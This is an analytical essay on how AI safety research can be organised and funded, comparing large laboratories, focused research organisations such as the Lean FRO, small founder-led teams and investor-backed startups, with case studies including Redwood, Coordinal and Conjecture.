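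A single programme makes a large staff easier to use, because some people can prepare data while others train models or test the guardrail, and all of them need the same computing. Part of the work also has a clear test. If the system gives each of a thousand actions a 1% chance of causing harm, about ten should cause it. But nobody can run that test on catastrophes that have never happened, or on actions whose consequences people can't judge. So the engineering, though large and well defined, depends on an open scientific question.

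If the answer to that question is no, most of LawZero's staff will have worked on the wrong thing. Irving gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why Resolution would not concentrate on a single approach, even if time were very short. Extra computing brings diminishing gains within any one research area, so some of it is better used elsewhere. He also expects people to argue about timelines until the very end, so they may never agree on when to choose a single approach. And researchers who fear that their programme could suddenly close will struggle to do good work.

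However, Kelly thought that choosing what to discard was part of a research manager's most important task, and a laboratory whose directors are all secure may keep weak programmes for too long. LawZero, by contrast, has only one programme, and dropping it would mean changing what the organisation is.

LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, but two governments now provide much of its money. Canada's AI minister describes the grant as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different aim from making AI safe. Having two government funders limits the influence of either. Governments can support a laboratory for decades, as telephone customers did Bell Labs, but they can change their minds, as the UK did about a second round of the Alignment Project in 2026.

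### Does size help preparadigmatic work?

Bell Labs is weaker evidence for large alignment laboratories than its reputation suggests, because its physicists worked within an established paradigm. Nobody there knew in 1936 how to make a solid amplifier, but anyone could tell whether they had succeeded by comparing the input and output signals. The physicists also shared a well-tested theory, quantum mechanics. Alignment theorists, by contrast, often disagree about what they should be measuring.

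Claude Shannon's work at Bell Labs is a closer parallel. His information theory gave engineers a way to measure information in any form and did much to establish a new field. Tsao says the idea came from Shannon's exposure to real problems in cryptography and noisy communication. Shannon needed those problems and the freedom to think about them, but not a large team. Kelly believed that creative ideas begin "in the mind of a single person". The laboratory's thousands of other staff mattered much more once there was an idea to develop.

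Alignment may need many more ideas of that kind. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the field's concepts are useful but all have gaps that the central concepts of older sciences do not. He hopes that better definitions will be fairly easy to find, because so few people have looked. If he is right, the priority is to have more good researchers trying different approaches, whether or not they share an employer.

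Some theorists are staying outside Resolution. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. It aims to turn vague safety goals into precise definitions and then build mechanisms with provable guarantees, as cryptography did for secrecy. The theory groups ARC and Simplex are also growing. Funders will therefore be able to compare Resolution's divisions with independent groups working on similar problems.

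Irving's timetable also weakens the comparison with Bell Labs. He expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. The transistor took much longer, even with steady money and a clear test. Gillen thinks his team's research, like most safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. A long-lived laboratory makes sense for slow research like his, but Irving's timetable makes speed and access to current models more important. Resolution is trying to support both kinds of work, and a funder should ask what would happen to the slower divisions if the next fundraising round failed.

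The practical advantages of a large laboratory are more convincing than the claim that ideas will mix there. Small theory groups can't each afford a security team, large amounts of computing power and engineers to run AI agents, all of which help even when researchers disagree about everything else. It is plausible that ideas will mix, but the evidence so far is mainly the founders' own experience of working together.

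Funders can check that claim within a year or two. They could ask each director to name a result from another division that changed their team's plans, and ask independent theory groups the same question about one another's work. If the answers are similar, Resolution is mainly housing small teams together. The shared services could still make it worth funding, but funders could also offer those services to groups that want to stay independent.

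Resolution could also copy Bell Labs' systems engineering, which is the part it most obviously lacks. If systems engineers made up 10% of the staff, as Kelly had it, a laboratory of 60 people would have six. They would need to know how developers train and monitor their models, and to understand the theory well enough to see which gaps matter. Irving expects Resolution to recommend training methods for developers to try, but acknowledges that outsiders may not be able to see much of what developers do. People who had recently worked on training at a frontier developer could supply some of that knowledge, and a funder could pay for all six systems engineers for about $2.4 million a year.

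## Setting up a focused research organisation

Unlike Resolution and LawZero, a focused research organisation (FRO) has a closing date from the start. When its money ends, the founders either shut it down or turn it into something else. Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders since 2021 and launched almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. The funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so some AI safety donors already know the form.

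### From bottleneck to exit

Setting up an FRO takes six steps. Suppose the founders want to build shared software for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, so that small groups no longer write and then abandon their own.

1. Find a bottleneck that no existing institution will remove. Developers and governments already pay for some testing software, so the founders would have to show that these buyers won't produce a version everyone can use.
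2. Check that the task is finite. "Improve evaluations" has no end. Building software that can run every published biology and hacking test on any model does, although somebody will still have to update it.
3. Write a technical plan. It should set measurable goals and name a result that would persuade the founders to stop.
4. Recruit 10 to 30 full-time staff. For testing software, most of them would be engineers.
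5. Raise $20–50 million for three to seven years. At $400,000 per employee a year, the same illustrative figure as before, 20 people for five years cost $40 million.
6. Plan where the product will go. Convergent's labels for the destinations are ".org" for a permanent foundation, ".gov" for a public good that a state supports, and ".com" for a company. The testing software might go to the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff could be among its first users.

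The first step is hard because few scientists look for such gaps. Marblestone and Gamick found that researchers busy with experiments and papers seldom sketch an FRO unless they see a credible offer of funding. Convergent therefore asks scientists what their field is missing and why, talks to funders at the same time, and discards anything an existing institution could do. It prefers basic gaps, where one new tool would make many later inventions possible, and guesses that the sciences have 100 to 200 gaps that would suit an FRO.

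Marblestone and Gamick know of no organisation besides Convergent that is dedicated to creating FROs, and this shortage limits how much funding FROs can use. Convergent has raised about $80 million a year on average. If all of that annual amount had gone to AI safety, it would be less than 5% of what safety funders expect to give in 2026.

### Lessons from the first launches

Convergent modelled many of its early milestones on those of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which writes specific numerical targets into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in autumn 2025 that this had gone wrong because teams could not predict years ahead which targets would still be the right ones. Convergent now asks for a fixed long-term aim and intermediate goals that can change, and teams revise their near-term goals several times a year. It also sets go/no-go points, where a team tests the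 project's premise and may abandon the project.

Flexible goals make it harder for a funder to tell a sensible change of plan from an excuse. Convergent deals with this by sitting on each FRO's board and acting as an intermediary with its funders. It can hold a team to its most important milestones, support a change of direction or help replace executives. A donor who sets up an FRO without Convergent would need to find someone else to do this.

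Many founders also lacked management training, since graduate schools rarely teach scientists to run large projects. Some struggled to make big decisions quickly, to release work before it felt perfect or to manage a growing staff. Convergent now recommends that founders get executive coaching and, early on, hire operational and technical leads with industry experience.

Raising more money midway was also difficult, especially for fast-moving teams. Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. It would also like to begin some projects with just enough money to find out whether a full FRO is practical. A funder can meet both aims by paying for a short trial and then committing the whole budget at once, but the founders need to know in advance what result the funder requires.

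Finally, a proof of concept was not enough to attract users. Convergent now expects FROs to develop products much as a company would, and each one recruits a committee of experts to help spread its work. Marblestone and Gamick list nine FROs with their contributions or "proof of use", but only the entry for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, names outside users. The other entries describe technical results, such as a telescope prototype that has recorded first light. Several of these projects are young, so the lack of named users does not mean they have failed, but it leaves the case that FROs can change a whole field heavily dependent on Lean.

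Good scientists were willing to give up academic freedom to work in a close team, despite early fears that they would not be. Recruits included heads of university departments. FROs still struggled to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid posts. An AI safety FRO would face that problem more often, because the people it needs could work for a frontier developer.

All these lessons come from people who run the programme and raise money for it. Their admissions about milestones and users are easier to trust than their general enthusiasm, since they had little reason to invent such admissions. Outside evidence is scarce. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced a study of the first British group of founders, based on interviews and documents, but the university is running it with Convergent's British arm. There seems to be no independent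 comparison of FROs with similar projects funded in other ways.

### The Lean FRO

A proof written in Lean is a computer program, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows logically. The language is older than the FRO, and its chief architect, Leo de Moura, shared a 2025 award for a 2015 paper on it. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use and better at handling large projects and filling in routine steps of a proof. Its first funding came from the Simons and Sloan foundations and the philanthropist Richard Merkin. The FRO started with a working product and a community of users, which removed much of the usual risk, so its example makes the form look less risky than it usually is.

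*The State of Lean* (De Moura, 2026) reports more than 90,000 installations of Lean's main editing tool since the beginning of 2024. More than 50 university courses use the language, as do Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and several AI startups. In July 2025 the financier Alex Gerko gave $10 million, half to the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and half to a three-year FRO project with five engineers to improve the experience of using Lean. The FRO was two years into its term by then, so mid-course fundraising can work for a team that already has users.

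Lean became much more important when AI systems began writing proofs, because a model can produce a long, convincing argument that contains an error. Google DeepMind used Lean in the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge released the proof within 17 million lines of Lean code. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative had each checked it by 21 November, the day after the announcement.

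Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the computer is far pickier than he is, but that he does not yet understand why the theorem is true. Mathematicians who accept such a proof before understanding it rely on Lean's kernel, the roughly 8,000 lines of code that check everything else. The FRO wants them to be able to check the kernel too. It encourages other programmers to write kernels in different languages, which are unlikely to all share the same fault, and it is adding simple commands for rechecking a proof with several kernels. Few companies would have a reason to pay for this work, and it would be hard to publish as research, but it benefits everyone who uses Lean.

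AI has also changed how the Lean FRO plans its work. Its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 replaces yearly plans with six-month ones, because the field is changing too quickly to plan a year ahead. The team has decided not to build a debugger, although users keep asking for one, because AI agents are already very good at finding bugs. In a newer project called Hex, staff write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the code and the proofs that it is correct.

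The five-year mission ends in mid-2028, but Lean will need maintenance for as long as people use it. The FRO's finite task was to get Lean to the point where a permanent body could take over. In an earlier roadmap, the Lean FRO planned to move to a foundation like those behind Rust and Linux, with a financial model that could sustain it. De Moura has also said that 2026 will be the last year of significant changes to the language and its standard library, which should make it cheaper to maintain. The current roadmap gives no date for the foundation. AI companies could easily afford to support it, but each may prefer to let the others pay, so funders should ask for commitments well before 2028.

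### Attempts to use the form for safety

Convergent and ARIA included mathematics for safe AI among the themes of their British call. One of the five teams they selected planned verifiable hardware for governing AI, according to ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*. Such hardware could help outsiders confirm how people use AI systems. The teams spent six months developing their plans with coaching from Convergent, and ARIA expected to fund one or two of them.

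ARIA funded two finalists, neither of them working on AI safety. *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced £14 million (about $19 million) for Meridial, which is building a microscope to track connections in living brains, and £7 million (about $9.5 million) for Echo Labs, which will measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. Both awards are below Convergent's usual range. ARIA did not explain why it passed over the hardware team, and a competition with five finalists is weak evidence about safety FROs in general. However, such a team would have particular trouble finding users, since its product would be useless unless chipmakers and governments adopted it.

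In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a much larger project, a $100 million FRO that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into the programming language Rust before 2030. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers can exploit these errors to steal data or take control. Bradley and Sastry cite estimates that such errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in this code. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, prevents most of them by rejecting unsafe uses of memory.

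The project meets the first of the six conditions well. Thousands of companies may depend on a library that a handful of volunteers maintain, and each company would rather someone else paid to fix it. Dnsmasq, a networking program found in many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers found its serious memory errors in 2017. The task is also finite, and engineers can translate libraries separately. Bradley and Sastry considered a government team and another DARPA programme, but preferred an FRO because it could hire more freely, take private money and change its methods as AI improved.

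Bradley and Sastry budget about $14 million a year, including benefits and taxes, for 43 staff, which is more than the usual FRO has, and another $1 million a year for AI services. Fifteen engineers would validate the translations, which works out at about 1.3 million lines per engineer a year, or nearly 6,000 every working day. No one can review code carefully at that speed, so the plan depends on automated checks that the new code does what the old code did. Bradley and Sastry plan to build such checks, and they admit that existing tests may not be enough.

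They estimate savings of $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Each memory error would then cost about $27,000 on average, so to save that much, the code would need to contain roughly 74,000 of them. The savings could be much smaller if the libraries contain fewer errors or if their users are slow to switch to the new versions.

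Government money for similar organisations is growing, but little of it is for safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to fund independent, full-time teams in stages through a programme it first called Tech Labs (NSF, 2025). In May 2026 it renamed the programme X-Labs and announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years. According to R&D World, selected teams first receive up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. Those that pass can win $10–50 million a year for two to three years, and then the same for a second period of two to three years. A team that passed every stage would receive between $40 million and $300 million, up to six times the budget of the largest standard FRO.

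The topics so far are scientific instruments, quantum systems and AI for physical systems. NSF has previewed two more, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". None of them is AI safety. Planning was due to start in December 2026, and NSF does not appear to have named any winners. As of the summer, it had not written the criteria for moving from planning to full funding.

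X-Labs also differ from FROs in purpose. NSF wants technology that private investors will take up, while an FRO builds things that investors would not pay for. In *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), the programme's director, Adam Russell, says he is interested in funding teams instead of projects. Convergent, by contrast, starts with a bottleneck and then looks for a team. Russell's approach might suit a safety group whose plan is still vague, but such a group does not obviously fit any of the current topics.

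### When AI does the work first

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, finished a project that looks very much like an FRO's. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had historically taken experts years, including 20 person-years for the seL4 operating system kernel. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

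The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes but can never try every input. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program would not crash on any input up to a certain size, and then wrote a proof. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so people did not have to read them line by line. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why ordinary testing had missed it.

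The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time. Most phones and servers use other processors, and a proof about one processor's machine code does not automatically apply to another's. A program that doesn't crash can still give an attacker the wrong file.

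The project has therefore weakened the case for the Great Refactor as written, although it has not completed the refactor. The project gives some of the same protection without requiring volunteers to learn a new language. The table shows which parts of the FRO's budget now look most doubtful. Staff costs exclude benefits and taxes, and the last column is a judgement.

| Item in the Great Refactor's budget | Cost per year | Could AI agents replace most of it? |
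|---|---|---|
| 15 Rust engineers to validate translations | $3 million | Probably, where a proof or a thorough automated test is possible |
| 3 formal verification experts | $0.66 million | Most of the proof writing, but not the choice of what to prove |
| 5 staff to help users adopt the new code | $1 million | Only partly, because maintainers have to trust the change |
| Grants to maintainers | $2 million | No |
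| AI services | $1 million | This item would probably need to grow |

Bradley and Sastry partly foresaw this. They advise against spending heavily on specialised translation tools because general AI models will improve anyway. Yet they budget about $14 for staff for every dollar for AI. If the FRO had hired its full team in early 2026, it would have been less than a year into a five-year plan when Anthropic published.

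The same thing happened in mathematics a month earlier. Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that people had expected the job to take years. A team funded to write that code by hand would have lost its purpose, but the Lean FRO became more useful because the AI needed a language that people already trusted. An FRO's plan is safer if cheaper AI labour increases demand for its product than if its product is that labour.

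Before funding an FRO, a donor could ask what work would remain if coding and proof writing became ten times cheaper next year. In software security, that would include choosing which libraries matter, deciding what to prove about them, getting maintainers to accept the changes and updating proofs as the code changes. Nobody has to do this for the 123 libraries indefinitely, so there may still be room for an FRO, probably with fewer engineers and a shorter first term. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and a concrete plan for getting people to use the verified code.

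### Which safety problems suit an FRO

An FRO suits a problem if competent people agree on what success would look like, a team can divide the work and no one would pay for a result that everybody can use. If customers would pay, a company can probably raise more money and serve them for longer. Plausible candidates for an FRO include shared testing software, verified access controls for AI systems and hardware for confirming that a developer is keeping an agreement. Convergent is investigating how FROs could help with controlling AI systems and with cybersecurity.

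Alignment theory is a poor fit for a focused research organisation, even with Convergent's more flexible milestones. Those milestones let a team change its methods but not its aim, and alignment theorists disagree about the aim. A theory group that had to name its product in advance would commit itself to one camp's definition of the problem, and the other camps would have little reason to use what it built. The closing date is a further problem, because a team with two years of funding left will favour something it can finish.

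Sparse autoencoders illustrate the risk of committing an FRO to one technique. In 2023 it would have sounded reasonable to set up a five-year FRO that used them to map the features of many models in detail. The FRO could have set measurable goals and met them, but by 2025, less than halfway through its term, researchers no longer treated sparse autoencoders as the one answer.

An FRO can still help an unsettled field by building a tool that does not depend on any one theory. Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain works, but E11 Bio, one of Convergent's FROs, can aim to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper, and anyone can check whether it has succeeded. The equivalent in interpretability might be software that makes it much cheaper to record and alter what happens inside large open-weight models. Before paying for it, a funder could ask researchers with competing theories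 whether they would use it, and have some of them test an early version during a six-month trial.

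## Starting and growing small founder-led teams

A founder who can't yet specify the finished product, or who doesn't want a closing date, will usually start a small open-ended team instead of an FRO. Several of the best-known safety organisations began this way, and most are young. Redwood Research started in 2021, FAR.AI in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023.

### Why a small team can move quickly

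Rishub Jain joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023 and looked for ways to combine people and AI in overseeing other AI systems. In 2024 Jain and colleagues found that the combination was only modestly better than AI alone at spotting weaknesses. The result discouraged some of the team. Jain thought they had only begun to explore the idea, so he left the team and continued the work in his own time, paying for some of the computing himself. NDTV Profit reports that he left DeepMind in May 2026 and started a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with Joshua Jacob, who had also worked at Google. By August they had raised $6.5 million and secured pledges for another $4.2 million.

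At DeepMind, Jain had to persuade a team, whereas starting his own required a cofounder and a willing funder. A new team also has very little to coordinate and can change its plan in an afternoon. Hiring is simpler too, because applicants know what the team is for and the founder can judge them on the one line of work that matters.

The drawback of a founder-led team is that nobody inside has much power to tell the founder that the idea is poor. Jain's former colleagues may have been right, and Sampura plans to find out by publishing a leaderboard that compares its mixed system with AI-only systems and with human reviewers. Both founders accept that AI alone might perform best. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that a general benchmark can settle much. She draws a comparison with drugs, which regulators approve for a particular illness and dose, not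 as safe in general.

Sampura's size was partly the funder's idea. Jain first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. If the $6.5 million has to last the 18 months of Coefficient Giving's support, it could pay for about 11 people at the illustrative $400,000 each a year. Hiring that many people would be a lot of work for two founders who are also trying to do the research.

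### The argument for many more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued for starting more such teams in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), written soon after he founded Apollo. He agreed that newcomers should normally join an existing organisation, learn from its senior staff and help it grow. But he thought existing organisations were growing far too slowly to take on the people who wanted to work on safety. He thought the applicants in Apollo's first hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations.

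Hobbhahn guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure includes only people who could contribute within a month of starting, while the higher one adds those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for either estimate. Independent research on a grant was a weak alternative, because people with families or established careers would rarely take the risk.

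He also thought that failed organisations would do the field little harm. Many of their staff would otherwise not have worked on safety, and they could take their new skills elsewhere. Funders could therefore offer a group of up to five people $100,000–300,000 each to try something for about a year.

Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. It nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so he was right that existing organisations would not grow at anything like that rate, but this doesn't show that new ones could have.

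The main objection is that experienced leads are scarce, as MATS's interviewers heard again two years later. If every new organisation takes a lead from an old one, the field gains a name and a payroll to run but no extra supervision. Hobbhahn had three answers:

- People learn to lead by leading, and many juniors could already run a project for three to ten people.
- A new team does not need a great agenda at first. It can spend a year repeating or extending other people's work.
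- Many good mentors hold comfortable jobs at large AI companies, where they supervise few newcomers, and new organisations might draw some of them out.

In the supervision model, the first answer corresponds to a higher promotion rate, and the last brings in leads from outside. Both depend on whether the new founders can lead. A junior who starts an organisation gets the title of lead immediately, but in alignment theory it might take years to find out whether they have the judgement the role requires.

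Hobbhahn's point about cost holds up less well today. In 2023, when money was short, a failed team mostly used up money. Now it uses up a year or two of able people's time and some of a grantmaker's, both of which are harder to replace than money.

### What became of eleven new organisations

Catalyze Impact, an incubator, ran a pilot programme in London in the winter of 2024–25. Catalyze Impact (2025) reports that the programme drew more than 200 applicants and produced 11 organisations. The incubator thinks AI safety has money but not enough talented founders.

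Catalyze published varied plans for the 11 organisations. TamperSec was building a box for AI hardware that deletes a secret key if anyone tampers with it, More Light wanted to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and Anchor Research wanted to test how AI agents behave over days or weeks. A single funder could easily have paid for nine of the organisations in full. Together, those nine sought at most about $5.3 million, which is less than Sampura alone has raised.

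Catalyze's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, a proposal with later updates, set targets before the programme started. At least 30% of the organisations were to raise more than $1 million within a year, which would mean four of the 11, and three in five participants were to find a cofounder and still be working with them four months after the programme. At least seven of the 11 launched with only one named founder, so matching cofounders seems to have been harder than Catalyze expected.

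The organisations Catalyze incubated raised small sums at first. Of three it singled out as promising, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000, Coordinal Research $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. According to Catalyze's *Our AI safety incubator*, most of the roughly 15 organisations it had incubated by early 2026 had raised six or seven figures. That range runs from $100,000 to nearly $10 million, so it does not show whether four of the original 11 passed $1 million.

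At most nine of the 11 can have survived in their original form. Two founders, Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, arrived with nearly the same plan, to automate safety research with AI agents. They joined forces as Coordinal, which Mehta wound down in 2026. There seems to be no public count of how many of the other nine are still operating. One closure among ten young organisations would be a good record, but there may have been others.

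### What running a tiny organisation costs

Coordinal's history illustrates the overhead that every new team must repeat. Mehta spent most of the first half of 2025 on grant applications and demonstrations. Coordinal then had to incorporate, set up payroll, file taxes and agree who owned the code. Mehta parted amicably from two successive cofounders, and each parting took additional time and legal work. He also worked as both research engineer and cloud engineer, often alone.

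Coordinal never had enough money to stop fundraising for long. Mehta puts the investment it received at $125,000, more than half of which went on computing and contractors. The rest would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. Meanwhile, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, overtook the software Mehta had built for running agents.

Early in 2026 Mehta spent about $30,000 on computing and roughly tripled Coordinal's score on a test of AI research skills in a month, though newer models soon matched that score. A friend who tried the app Coordinal was building for researchers couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million to build a system for replicating research, but it declined in April, saying he had too little research experience.

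Catalyze's *AI safety seed funding network* tells donors that $50,000–300,000 can be enough to launch an ambitious organisation. Mehta now suspects that grants too small for the work may do net harm, because they keep a founder trying without making success possible. Both could be right, depending on the project. That much will let two or three people spend half a year finding out whether they work well together, which is how Hobbhahn suggested starting, but it won't pay for a cloud platform to compete with frontier developers' products.

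Splitting researchers into small teams also increases overhead across a field. If each team of five researchers needs one person to handle money, hiring and legal matters, 12 teams would need 12 such people for 60 researchers, whereas a single organisation with 60 researchers might need only six. Teams can avoid part of this cost by using a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends them its legal status and accounts, but founders still have to talk to funders and settle disputes with their cofounders themselves.

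### Project Tailwind

*Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, identifies talent as the bottleneck, as Catalyze does, but has much more money behind it. It asks for "philanthropic founders", people who will build things that markets won't provide. Coefficient Giving is taking applications, sending out talent scouts and paying a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

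Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a first stage of funding that lasts nine to 18 months and a second that provides $2–20 million over 18 to 36 months. The smallest first-stage grant, $200,000, is more than Coordinal raised in total. A team that is doing well after three months can apply for the second stage immediately, and founders may pay themselves properly. These terms would have addressed several of Mehta's complaints, though not the one about relying on a single large funder.

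Tailwind also tells some people not to found anything. It advises applicants to talk first to anyone already working on the problem, and it will consider funding a new team inside an existing organisation. This is sensible advice, and Thibodeau and Mehta might have saved some months by meeting before they wrote separate plans.

It is too early for results. The founders' previous jobs will be more informative than the number of organisations they start. Coefficient Giving hopes to attract staff especially from frontier developers. Some of these staff will already work on safety, and the field gains from their move only if they do more outside the company than inside it. A founder who had been building products at a frontier developer adds more to the field than one who leaves Redwood or METR.

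### Growing on grants

Redwood's own first attempt to grow went badly. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it $10 million in 2021, when it had little track record beyond its founders' reputations, and another $10 million in 2022. About a third of Redwood's funding paid for an office it ran for other safety organisations. The research team reached 15, or 20 with interns, and Redwood briefly brought in 30 to 50 juniors for one programme. By early 2023, after layoffs and departures, it had ten researchers and was abandoning both of its main lines of research.

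In March 2023, anonymous critics from within the field published a long assessment of Redwood. They thought it had too few senior machine learning researchers and had expanded projects before testing whether the ideas were sound. They guessed that 25–30% of its spending had gone on this premature growth, and they thought its output was poor for the money.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive at the time, agreed with much of this. He said Redwood's most important error was trying to grow too quickly, and that two people at Open Philanthropy had warned about it several times. But he thought the critics had misjudged which of Redwood's results mattered most, and denied that the team had started its failed first project without studying earlier work. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected to the critics' method, arguing that almost any ambitious project that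 fails looks doomed afterwards, so judging this way will make every ambitious group look bad, especially in its early years.

What happened next favours Steinhardt on the research and the critics on the hiring. Redwood went on to pioneer AI control, and the $70 million or more that Coefficient Giving approved in 2026 is over three times what Redwood had received by early 2023. A funder who looked only at output in 2023 might well have stopped paying. Yet Redwood did its later work with a small team. It had about ten researchers in 2023 and about ten technical staff in 2025. The funder's patience seems to have paid off, and the early headcount mostly did not. (One recovery proves little, of course, and Coefficient Giving is praising an organisation that it has funded from the start.)

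Redwood is now growing again, but with a line of work that other groups have taken up, which it lacked in 2021.

Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and builds benchmarks, may find growth easier. Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, which means growing by about 44% a year if it takes the full three years. This is almost the same rate as in the supervision model's first example. Its work is also easy to divide among teams, because one can build a benchmark while another gathers data or studies the economics of AI.

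FAR.AI has set itself a harder pace. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced in January 2026 that the organisation would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. With one lead for every three juniors, a group of 15 has about four leads and a group of 30 needs seven or eight. After a year of promotions and departures, FAR.AI would have between five and six, so it would have to recruit about two from outside. It also promised to start a technical governance team and to take more than 20 fellows a year, who need supervision as well.

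FAR.AI has several sizeable funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so no one of them can easily decide what it studies. Redwood's critics worried about its closeness to its main funder, which had an executive on Redwood's board and many staff working in Redwood's office. They argued that Redwood had little reason to write up its research for outsiders, because the people who paid for it already knew what it was doing. Thomas's reply did not address that argument. The warning is fair for any nonprofit with one dominant funder, since its work can drift towards whatever that funder's staff find convincing, much as a company drifts towards its largest customer.

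### Growing on investment

Investors can provide far more money than donors. The Economist counted 29 AI laboratories, or "neolabs", founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. That averages about $800 million each and is more than 12 times what all AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Few of them are mainly safety organisations, so for a safety funder, most of the $23 billion is evidence only of how much investors will pay for well-known researchers.

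Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months, and its reported total has since reached $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its researchers have considerable freedom because they have no customers to satisfy while they build it. But the company plans to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. The investors who valued it at $32 billion presumably want superintelligence as well as safety, and outsiders cannot yet tell which the company would prioritise if the two conflicted.

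Goodfire, the interpretability startup, is a better example of investors funding safety research itself. It raised $150 million in 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026). Hobbhahn had predicted something similar in 2023, reasoning that businesses would pay to learn what goes on inside their models and where those models fail.

### How customers change the research

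Revenue helps when the customer's problem is also a safety problem. In Goodfire's case, a tool that explains why a model gave a bad answer is worth money to the business running the model, and may also help researchers look for deception. Investors have also funded work that outsiders can use, such as Cammarata's audit of an open-weight model, which used computing on a scale that few academic grants would cover. But a funding round shows only that investors expect the company to find customers, and customers are unlikely to pay Goodfire to settle what it means to understand a network.

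TamperSec's plan relies on a similar overlap between two buyers' needs. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to stop thieves from copying it, and a government checking an AI treaty wants to know that nobody has altered the chips. One tamper-proof box could serve both, so TamperSec can sell to companies now and have a tested product ready if governments ever need it for a treaty.

Conjecture, a London alignment company founded in late 2021, shows how a safety startup can be pulled towards commercial work. Its founders made it a for-profit so they could raise money quickly and still expand alignment research. In 2022 the company raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and grew from four people to at least 22. It then sought a larger round from investors who cared about safety, but this largely failed, and it turned more towards ordinary venture capital. In early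 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech transcription tool.

Transcription has many customers but almost nothing to do with alignment. The critics who had written about Redwood estimated that about a third of Conjecture's team was working on products. They argued that Conjecture had grown before it had promising results and had no clear plan for conflicts between profit and safety. They also expected it to face pressure to build more capable models of its own, because competitors with better models could copy any successful product.

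Conjecture called the assessment a hit piece and said it criticised strategies the company had already dropped, but agreed that its research output had been weak. It also thought the critics had picked the wrong target, since much larger companies were openly trying to build superintelligence. One commenter asked how the critics could know what the investors wanted without speaking to them. Another replied that it is reasonable to assume venture capitalists want profits until someone shows otherwise, which seems right.

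The investors' effect on Conjecture's research itself is harder to judge. The company gave up interpretability for a new approach, cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI systems whose reasoning people can follow. Several interpretability researchers then left, including Lee Sharkey. But Conjecture had been unhappy with its early results and might have changed course even with grant funding. The transcription tool is the clearer sign of commercial pressure, because a grant-funded team would have had no reason to build it.

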